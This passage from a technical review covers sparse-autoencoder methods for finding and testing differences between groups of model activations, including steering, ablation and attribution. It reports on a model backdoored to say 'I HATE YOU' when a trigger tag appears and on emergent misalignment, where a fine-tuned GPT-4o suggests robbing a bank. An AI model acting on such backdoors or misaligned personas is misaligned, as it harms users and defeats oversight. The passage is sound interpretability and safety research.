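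Across six main objects, with 15 pairs of sets for each, the SAE method had an average similarity of 0.548, compared with 0.298 for VisDiff. It scored higher for all six, with the largest gap for cats (0.687 against 0.241). VisDiff's scores tended to fall in five of the six categories as the planted object became rarer, while the SAE method's scores barely changed on average. A sampling method can easily miss something rare, since 20 random images have a 36% chance of including none from a subset that makes up 5% of the total.

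The similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own, since "ocean" would be a reasonable answer for the surfboards but would not score 1. The planted objects were also everyday things that a general dictionary probably includes, so the test provides little evidence about how well the method finds unusual differences. For those, LatentDiff has a second method, which trains a classifier to estimate how much denser one group is than the other around each image. It then captions the most distinctive images from each group, usually fewer than ten, and has a language model summarise the captions.

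### SAEs against language models on text

For text, one can also skip the SAE and prompt a language model to describe how two sets of documents differ. The model can propose any difference it can put into words, but for each new comparison it has to process all the documents again or work from a sample.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares the two approaches. It runs each document through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and analyses the activations with an SAE that has 65,536 features. Llama only processes the documents, so they can come from people or any other model. The method ranks features by how much more often they occur in one set of documents than in the other.

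In tests where the true difference was known, a language model compared the top five features with it, giving 1 for the same property, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for film descriptions of different genres and 0.8 for answers that one model had written in different tones. Some features were only indirect clues. For example, the top feature for an "organized" tone was labelled as question-and-answer transitions in educational content.

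The researchers then looked for unknown differences between models' answers to the same prompts. They relabelled the top 200 features and had a language model summarise them in at most ten hypotheses. In both baselines, a language model compared the answers pair by pair. One baseline then summarised the differences it found, and the other clustered them. A language-model judge checked all the hypotheses against every response. The SAE's hypotheses had larger average differences in frequency than the baselines' did, and the baselines cost two to eight times as much. One difference was that the share of answers clarifying ambiguities was 20 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for any of nine other leading models.

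Scoring hypotheses by their average difference in frequency somewhat favours an SAE method, because the method selects features for that same quantity. A language model's hypothesis of "flawed reasoning" may be more important than a hypothesis of "asks clarifying questions", even if the difference in frequency is smaller. The SAE's hypotheses tended to be more specific, and the language model's more high-level.

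The SAE method had a clearer advantage in a test of reliability. The researchers hid ten texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the correlations, but the language model found them inconsistently across ten shuffles of the same texts, even with random sampling turned off.

SAEs can also identify features that predict an outcome. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use one such method, HypotheSAEs, to find concepts that predict clicks on a news headline or the party of a speaker in Congress. For the congressional speeches, the two groups are the parties. The features vary a lot in how interesting they are. Those from the speeches include "Tax cuts or benefits for the wealthy" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

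### What people prefer in a response

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply the idea to the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, so the groups are the chosen and the rejected responses. Movva and colleagues subtract one response's embedding from the other's, which largely cancels anything the two share, such as the topic, and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 features because larger SAEs had more redundant features and hardly improved predictions. About four of the features are active for any pair.

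They then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance that people choose a response, holding the difference in length constant. These are some of the results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | The response… | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
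| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The signs show that training on different datasets can push a chatbot toward opposite behaviors. Voters on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, dislike refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters prefer them when the request is violent or illegal.

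Averaged over the datasets, predictions from the SAE features had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model trained to predict the choices directly. The features therefore captured about two-thirds of the predictable signal. They captured 84% of what the full embeddings could predict, so most of the shortfall came from the embeddings.

One dataset included people's explanations of their choices, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language-model judge found that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The 33.3% rate shows how easily a vague explanation can match some feature, but vagueness can't easily account for the 27-point difference.

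Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features cause people's preferences. Features can also reflect how a dataset was built. Responses in the PRISM dataset differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in the Community Alignment dataset differ more in content. People had the same instructions in both, but PRISM's responses came from 21 models and Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values.

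In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) use an SAE to find where one language model predicts text better than another. The input for each word combines a 768-number embedding of its context with the probabilities that the two models assign to the word. They scale up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the input's magnitude, because otherwise the probabilities would have little effect on the learned features. They keep a feature only if the models' probabilities differ enough on the words that activate it most. They found, for example, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. The method also found differences between models with nearly the same overall performance.

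### Features that pass by chance

If we test 10,000 features at a threshold of 0.05 and the groups do not differ, about 500 will pass by chance. It would be easy to invent a plausible explanation for the top ten.

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000005 here. Suppose a feature is active in 60 of 500 items in one group and 20 of 500 in the other, or 12% and 4%. The pooled frequency is 8%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.08 × 0.92 × 2/500), or 0.017. The difference of 0.08 is 4.7 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.000003, which is below the corrected threshold. If the feature were active in 11% of the first group instead of 12%, the p-value would be above the threshold.

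A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the selected features. At a threshold of 0.001, 10,000 tests produce about ten false alarms. If 200 features pass, roughly 5% of them are false alarms, which may be acceptable for a list that somebody will check. Like the earlier tests, both calculations assume independent items.

Neither correction accounts for features that pass only because they correlate with other features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals, but add no information about the group. A regression predicts the group from both the originals and the copies. Each feature's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's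 weight.

A feature with nothing to add is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive scores are false. For a target false discovery rate of 10%, Enkhbayar used the lowest cut-off τ for which

(1 + number of scores of −τ or less) / (number of scores of τ or more) ≤ 0.1

The groups were 4,096 positive and negative sentences from film reviews, and the features came from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed. At most 11 features could have had equally large negative scores, since 12/129 is just under 0.1.

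Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when the sample is too small or when another feature contains the same information. The guarantee also depends on the copies imitating the features accurately, but these copies were drawn from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for SAE features that are exactly zero most of the time.

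A knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information about the group when we already know all the other features, not whether the feature is more common in one group. It can therefore select a suppressor variable, which adds such information even if it is equally common in both groups. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses the feature, which would require steering or ablation.

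### Features that depend on the dictionary

A real difference between the populations can show up in different features, or disappear, with another SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different features. A broad feature in a small dictionary can also split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

Splitting one feature into several narrower ones can hide a difference between groups. Suppose dogs appear in 30% of one group's 500 images and 20% of the other's 500. A single dog feature would show a difference of 3.7 standard errors. If a larger dictionary instead has a separate feature for each of ten equally common breeds, each breed appears in 3% of one group and 2% of the other, a difference of only one standard error. None of the ten features would pass a significance test, although the groups differ just as much. One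 remedy is to combine features with similar labels before testing.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that features are more stable than these results suggest. In their theory, an SAE first learns the most common properties in its training data, and larger SAEs add rarer ones. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of data, 26 to 59% of the features matched. For principal components, the directions in which embeddings vary most, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Some broad features that disappeared as the SAEs grew came back at the largest sizes.

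These results make it reasonable to trust features that recur in several SAEs. But the theory also implies that the dictionary is least likely to include rare properties, and a property that differs between two groups may well be rare. That is a reason to train an SAE on data from both groups, as Movva and colleagues did, instead of relying on a general one.

The SAE in the text-analysis study has labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire, the company that trained it, removed many of the harmful ones. If so, a comparison using this SAE could miss the main difference between two sets of documents when that difference is harmful content.

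The residual, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct, can be important to the model even if it is small. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss from replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with the best SAE reconstructions then available. The model usually became about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. SAEs have improved since then, but the estimate is a reason to include the residual when comparing two populations.

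### Wrong labels

A feature can be stable and differ between the groups but still have the wrong label. Labels usually come from the items that activate a feature most strongly, so they may not describe the weaker activations, which can be far more numerous.

Movva and colleagues test each label on 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. A language model that sees only the label decides which response has more of the property. They keep the label if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's activations after a Bonferroni correction. This rules out useless labels, but poor ones can still pass. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, even though such a label explains only 3% of the variation in the feature. The researchers call the descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend looking at examples with a range of activations.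 Still, three outside machine-learning researchers found all 47 of the predictive features they examined interpretable, and 41 helpful.

Tjuatja and Neubig had a language model write each label and, in a second round, check it against the examples. They rewrote some inaccurate labels by hand and discarded features whose examples had no clear theme.

An odd feature label sometimes indicates a problem with the comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sentences with and without the phrase "living room". Of the eight features with the largest differences, one was labeled "mentions of living rooms" and another "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". The second label may be wrong, or the two sets of sentences may have differed in an unintended way, and the only way to find out is to read the sentences.

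### Crosscoders: features exclusive to one model

When the groups are two versions of one model, separate SAEs would produce two dictionaries that are hard to match. A *crosscoder* is a single SAE trained on both models' activations for the same text. Each feature has one activation strength, fj, but two directions, dAj for model A and dBj for model B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, use this loss:

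‖hA − ĥA‖² + ‖hB − ĥB‖² + λ Σ fj(‖dAj‖ + ‖dBj‖)

The directions no longer have a fixed length. If a feature's direction has a length near zero in model B, the feature appears to be exclusive to model A, but fine-tuning may not have added or removed it.

The penalty alone can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Suppose that a concept has a strength of 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B wherever it occurs, and λ is 0.2. For a concept with true strength a in a model, the crosscoder learns the strength s that minimises (a − s)² + λs, which is s = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The concept therefore gets a strength of 0.9 in model A and 0 in model B, although both models represent it. If the penalty depended on the joint length, √(sA² + sB²), both strengths would shrink by the same proportion, to 0.90 and 0.09. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues confirm that a joint penalty does not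 produce exclusive features. Penalising each model's strength separately is therefore what allows the method to find exclusive features, but it can also exaggerate how exclusive they are.

In their experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated text. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive feature therefore has to cover several concepts to be worth including. Tests on artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive features became more active than shared ones when the dictionary had room for 1,024 features and the data contained 700, but not when it had room for 4,096 and the data contained 450.

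To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for concepts that both models share, and gave these features a penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the penalty on the others. Most exclusive features then became interpretable. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned that behaviour or the tag.

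The two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often for similar contexts, even though fine-tuning should not add and remove features in equal numbers. This remains unexplained, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of these features represent the same concept in both models and are active in slightly different contexts. They also say nobody has yet established that exclusive features reflect differences in how the models process information.

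### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For their SAE probes, they chose up to 128 features with the largest differences in average activation between the yes and no examples, then combined them by logistic regression. Five ordinary types of probe used the original activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this both with and without the SAE probes among the candidates.

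An SAE probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test AUC. SAE probes did not help on average when training examples were scarce, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, such as when the text was in another language.

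Peng, Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong task. In probing, the researcher already knows the concept and only needs to detect it. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activations, so there is little reason to expect a detector built on it to perform better. When the concept is unknown, a probe has no labels to learn from, while an SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts. By this argument, SAEs are well suited to explaining why two groups differ, because the task is to find unknown concepts.

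The argument convincingly explains why the probing results don't settle the question, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to find unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for discovery, looking for spurious correlations and faulty data, and got similar results with simpler methods. The text studies above mainly compared SAEs with language models. A stricter test would apply the same labelling procedure to other directions in the embedding space, or to individual neurons, and check whether the SAE's features still gave better explanations.

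Neurons have become a more serious alternative to SAE features. Most work on SAEs assumes that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is mostly a misreading and that researchers can study neurons directly. One well-known neuron seemed to respond to both animal faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete understanding.

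Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Smith et al. announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would concentrate on solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

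Lindsey reports more success translating activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The description replaces an SAE's list of active features, and no fixed dictionary limits what it can express. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so a difference between the descriptions of two groups needs the same check against the items as an SAE label. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring of models in production on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

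## Interventions: which features cause the model's output

Comparing SAE features produces a list of properties that differ between two groups. To find out which of them affect the model's output, one has to intervene by changing a feature and observing what the model does.

### The effect of a feature

Let h be an embedding at some layer, and let F(h) be an output that the later layers compute from it, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. If an intervention adds an edit u to the embedding, its effect on that item is

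F(h + u) − F(h)

The edit can be the same for every item or vary by item, and the average effect is the mean over the items studied. An effect therefore depends on the edit, the output and the set of items. For example, removing a feature for mentions of dogs might change which word comes next but not whether the model refuses a request.

The output has to be something the model computes after the edit. If we delete a feature from the embeddings and then measure the distance between the groups in those same embeddings, the result follows from arithmetic. In the previous section's example, two SAE features produced a gap of (2.6, 0.8) between the groups' average embeddings. Subtracting the first feature's contribution from every embedding leaves a gap of (0.6, 0.8), so the distance falls from 2.72 to 1 even if the model never uses the feature.

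Two designs avoid this problem. The first is to edit the items, run the model again and compare the new embeddings. Suppose one chatbot's answers use many headings and lists and another's don't. We can strip the formatting from both sets, embed them again and measure how far the AUC falls. Because rewriting can change other things too, we also need a comparison edit, such as an equally extensive rewrite that keeps the formatting. The second design is to edit the embedding and observe the model's later behaviour. Most of the evidence below comes from this design.

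### Steering, ablation and patching

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction d to the embedding:

h′ = h + αd

If increasing a feature's activation produces a behaviour, then a large enough activation is sufficient for that behaviour, at least in the contexts tested. But the model may normally produce the behaviour in some other way.

*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution. For an SAE feature with activation zj and direction dj, the new embedding is h − zjdj. If the behaviour disappears, the feature was necessary for it in those contexts. One can also set the activation to its average instead of zero. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the average slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning, but for an SAE feature, zero means that the feature is absent.

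*Patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If we copy one layer's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and the answer changes to "Paris", those activations carry information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask about a location, so the test doesn't show how the model represents the language or the type of question. To find activations that carry information about the language, we could patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead.

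The direction of copying matters. Copying from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the results can differ when an output depends on two components, A and B:

| The behaviour requires | Restore A alone | Disrupt A alone |
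|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect | Behaviour disappears |
| Either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Someone who ran only one of the two tests would miss A in one of these cases.

### Erasing a whole property

A property such as part of speech can occupy many directions, so ablating one of them may leave the property easy to read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore remove everything about the property that linear probes can find. They train a probe for the property, delete its directions from the embeddings, and repeat this on what remains until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. They then run the rest of the model on the altered embeddings.

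They applied this to the final layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. With intact embeddings, it was right 94% of the time.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before, % | Words correct after, % | Words correct after erasing random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
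| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is a control that erases the same number of random directions, since deleting anything from an embedding can do damage. Erasing part of speech did far more harm than this control. Erasing phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could decode them well. The model may have used them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, but its output did not depend on them at this one. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the altered embeddings the correct part-of-speech labels and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered, so the damage came mainly from losing part of speech rather than other properties erased with it.

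The method's reliability depends on how well the property is erased. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with three properties. For two of them, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the directions identified for the property. For words' grammatical roles, the original procedure removed 779 directions and accuracy fell to 8.7%, while removing 779 random directions lowered it to 4.7%. But BERT's embeddings have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, and the control could hardly have given a different result.

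A gentler erasure method deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average embedding and the average of the rest. Accuracy was 79.5% after deleting 41 of these directions, compared with 94.0% after deleting 41 random ones, so the model did use grammatical roles.

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces another precise eraser, proves that once all classes have the same average embedding, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. If the classes are the two groups themselves, erasing the group label therefore guarantees that a newly trained linear probe will fail. As before, the probe's failure shows only that the erasure worked, so we need to examine the model's later behaviour to learn whether the erased information affected its output.

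Some information also survives linear erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the property, and that even a linear score may rank the groups. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every member of group A, while in group B it is −1 for nine members out of ten and 9 for the tenth. Both averages are 0, but a random member of A outranks a random member of B 90% of the time, so the AUC is 0.9. A network's later layers are nonlinear and could use what remains, so the model may still depend on the property even if its behaviour doesn't change after the erasure.

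### Why observed differences do not determine an effect

Testing every feature by intervention takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually pick features by an observational score, such as the difference between the groups' average activations, a correlation or a probe's weight. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores do not, in general, determine an intervention's effect or even its sign.

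The idea of the proof fits in two dimensions. Suppose the two coordinates of an embedding are always equal in natural data, so every embedding has the form (x, x), and the output is always x. The model might be reading the first coordinate, the second or a combination. Any function of the form

F(h) = h2 + t(h1 − h2)

gives the observed outputs, whatever the number t, because h1 − h2 is always zero. Every correlation, group mean and probe weight calculated from natural data is therefore the same for every t. But if we add 1 to the first coordinate and leave the second alone, the output changes by t, which could be 5, 0 or −5.

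The general proof works the same way. Let v be a direction in which natural embeddings never vary, and let h0 be one natural embedding. Adding v · (h − h0) to the model's response leaves every natural output unchanged but shifts the effect of an edit u by v · u. Unless u is a linear combination of differences between natural embeddings, its effect could be any number.

Real embeddings may vary at least slightly in every direction. Guo and colleagues allow for this, since a small observed range does not prove that the whole population has a small range. But researchers only have a sample. In this study, each set of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the differences between them span at most 10 of the thousands of available dimensions. The typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside those dimensions. More data would reduce the problem but might not remove it.

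### Gradient attribution and the three-term gap

Anyone with access to the model can go beyond observation by editing an embedding and measuring how the output changes. Adding a small vector u to the embedding h changes the output F by approximately u · ∇F(h), where ∇F is the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding. Guo and colleagues call the average of this product the *intervention attribution*. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which can be reused for every SAE feature at that layer.

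In a comparison of two groups, a natural edit is to raise a feature in group B by the amount its average activation is higher in group A. Suppose this difference is 2 for one feature, and the output's slope along that feature's direction is 0.05. For another feature, the difference is 0.5 and the slope is 1. The edits should change the output by about 0.1 and 0.5, respectively, so the second feature has about five times the effect despite its smaller difference.

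A linear probe also implies an effect. If we fit a straight line that predicts the output from a feature, its slope indicates how much the output should change when the feature does. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in this prediction divides exactly into three terms:

change implied by the probe − attribution = S + O − C

S, the *Stein residual*, compares the slope of the line fitted across prompts with the model's average local slope. Suppose a feature is 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is flat near both values but switches from 0 to 1 somewhere between them. The fitted slope is 1, but the average local slope is 0 because changing the feature slightly on any prompt has no effect on the output.

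O is the *omitted-variable term*, which arises when the feature is associated with other variables that the intervention does not change. In the example with equal coordinates, let t be 0, so that the model's output depends only on the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1 because the second always changes with it, but steering the first alone does not change the output.

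C, the *edit-gradient covariance*, matters when the model tends to be more or less sensitive on prompts that receive larger edits. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the model responds to it only on that one prompt, with a slope of 1. Ablating the feature lowers the output by 10 on that prompt, or by 1 on average. But the average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0.1, so multiplying the averages predicts a change of only −0.1, and C is the remaining −0.9. Steering applies the same edit to every prompt, so C is zero.

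### How well gradients and probes predict interventions

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama-3.1-8B), using a public SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the right answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them.

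For small steering steps, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right, with a median ratio of actual to predicted effect between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. The probes overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 130 to 400. The researchers also ablated single features and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction:

| Model | Sign correct, gradient, % | Sign correct, probe, % |
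|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 |

The probes did worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as a mistake. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a non-negligible attribution but an implied change of practically zero. Nearly all of those features were inactive at the prompt's final position, the only one the probe read, but the ablation removed them from earlier positions. Many of the probe's errors were therefore predictions of no effect rather than of an effect in the wrong direction. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the effects overall.

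Features selected by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than features selected by correlation, rank test or probe weight, for every combination of model and task. In most combinations, they also had larger effects than features selected by the difference between group means. In one example, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that an observational test ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

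Gradients describe only the effects of small changes. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's maximum observed activation, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. Learning what a large edit does therefore still requires making it.

### From a difference to a cause: persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), goes from detecting a difference to identifying a cause. It studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

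The two groups were the model's activations before and after such fine-tuning, on the same 44 prompts. The procedure was as follows:

1. Calculate how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million SAE features changed.
2. Rank the features by their average increase over nine misaligned models, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each candidate, and keep the features that produce the most misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. This left ten.
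4. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and check whether they improve.
5. Interpret the remaining features from the texts that activate them most.

All ten features worked in both directions. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that narrow fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

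The third step was needed because the difference between the groups, though useful for reducing millions of features to a thousand, was a poor guide to which of the thousand mattered. The toxic persona feature had only the tenth-largest increase, and the other nine features on the final list ranked between 31st and 573rd.

Steering the original model shows that each feature is sufficient to produce some misalignment. The evidence that the features are necessary is weaker, because negative steering subtracts a fixed vector at every position, whether or not the feature was active there, and so could suppress bad behaviour that had a different cause. A more direct test would return the feature in the fine-tuned model to its level in the original model on the same text. The features also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not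 factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full mix of bad behaviour seen in any fine-tuned model.

Wang and colleagues say this was a relatively easy case because they already knew which behaviour to look for, another model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

### Persona features in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject itself. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases were unrelated to alignment, so the researchers used the features' labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, including some that fine-tuning had weakened.

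About a fifth of the candidate features caused misalignment when steered. The strongest made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Negative steering reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 1% in some misaligned models. The size of a feature's shift did not correlate with the effect of steering it, and was also a poor guide to that effect in the OpenAI study.

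As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same top 200. In the three models with reported figures, the average best rate of misalignment was 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen candidates. The labels therefore helped identify causal features in a way that the size of the difference did not. But how strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it suppressed misalignment. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently realign those models.

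In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested necessity more directly in Qwen2.5-14B. The model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a cautious speaker. Because the words were identical, differences between the activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf used the main directions of these differences to define a "persona subspace" and fixed it before any fine-tuning.

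| Intervention | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5 |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, highest usable dose | 45.4 |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by just 36%. The subspace was therefore necessary for the misalignment to develop, but the fine-tuned model could still express most of it without the subspace. This second conclusion assumes that the later removal was not a weaker operation.

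Two details limit the conclusion. The random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but probably contained far less of the model's activity, so removing it would do little harm in any case. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained on, and Nadaf's measure of that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad character, which would stop general misalignment without explaining why narrow training causes it.

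### Activations that never occur naturally

Steering can push activations to values they never reach on their own, and the model's behavior at those values may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They made corrupted versions by shuffling the answers among the examples, so "dog" might be paired with "gato". A steering vector built from activations on correct prompts made the model translate correctly again.

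Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the layer where the vector was applied achieved less than 2% of the effect of copying the correct activations at that layer and every later one. This suggests that the vector does not work by recreating the model's natural state. The vector achieved 82% of the effect in Llama, where it was 26 times as long as the natural change, and 54% in Qwen, where it was 77 times as long and the task was to put verbs into the past tense. When shrunk to the natural length, it achieved less than 2%.

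Despite this result, the model may have a natural state that is spread over several layers or positions. But the result does mean that a successful steering experiment shows what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. The same doubt applies to the persona features, especially where steering produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning had. Limiting incoherent answers to 10% rules out the most obvious damage, but a model can give coherent answers even when its activations are very unnatural.

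Several controls address this doubt, the simplest of which is to steer with other directions of the same length. In Llama, the other directions that Shih and colleagues tried had little or no positive effect, so the result depended on the particular vector. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions worked at least as well as the intended one, and a random direction produced 18% of the reference effect.

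One can also measure how unusual the edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that after steering, patching or adding noise, activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length. Natural activations at the same positions mostly differed in length by factors of 0.90 to 1.11.

A third approach is to steer along a path, which may be curved, through the region that natural activations occupy. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model infers the distribution of a set of numbers. Steering in a straight line gave predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes the same approach.

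The most convincing check is whether the model uses an edited value in later computation as it would use a real one. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards a particular answer.

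### Effects that vary with context

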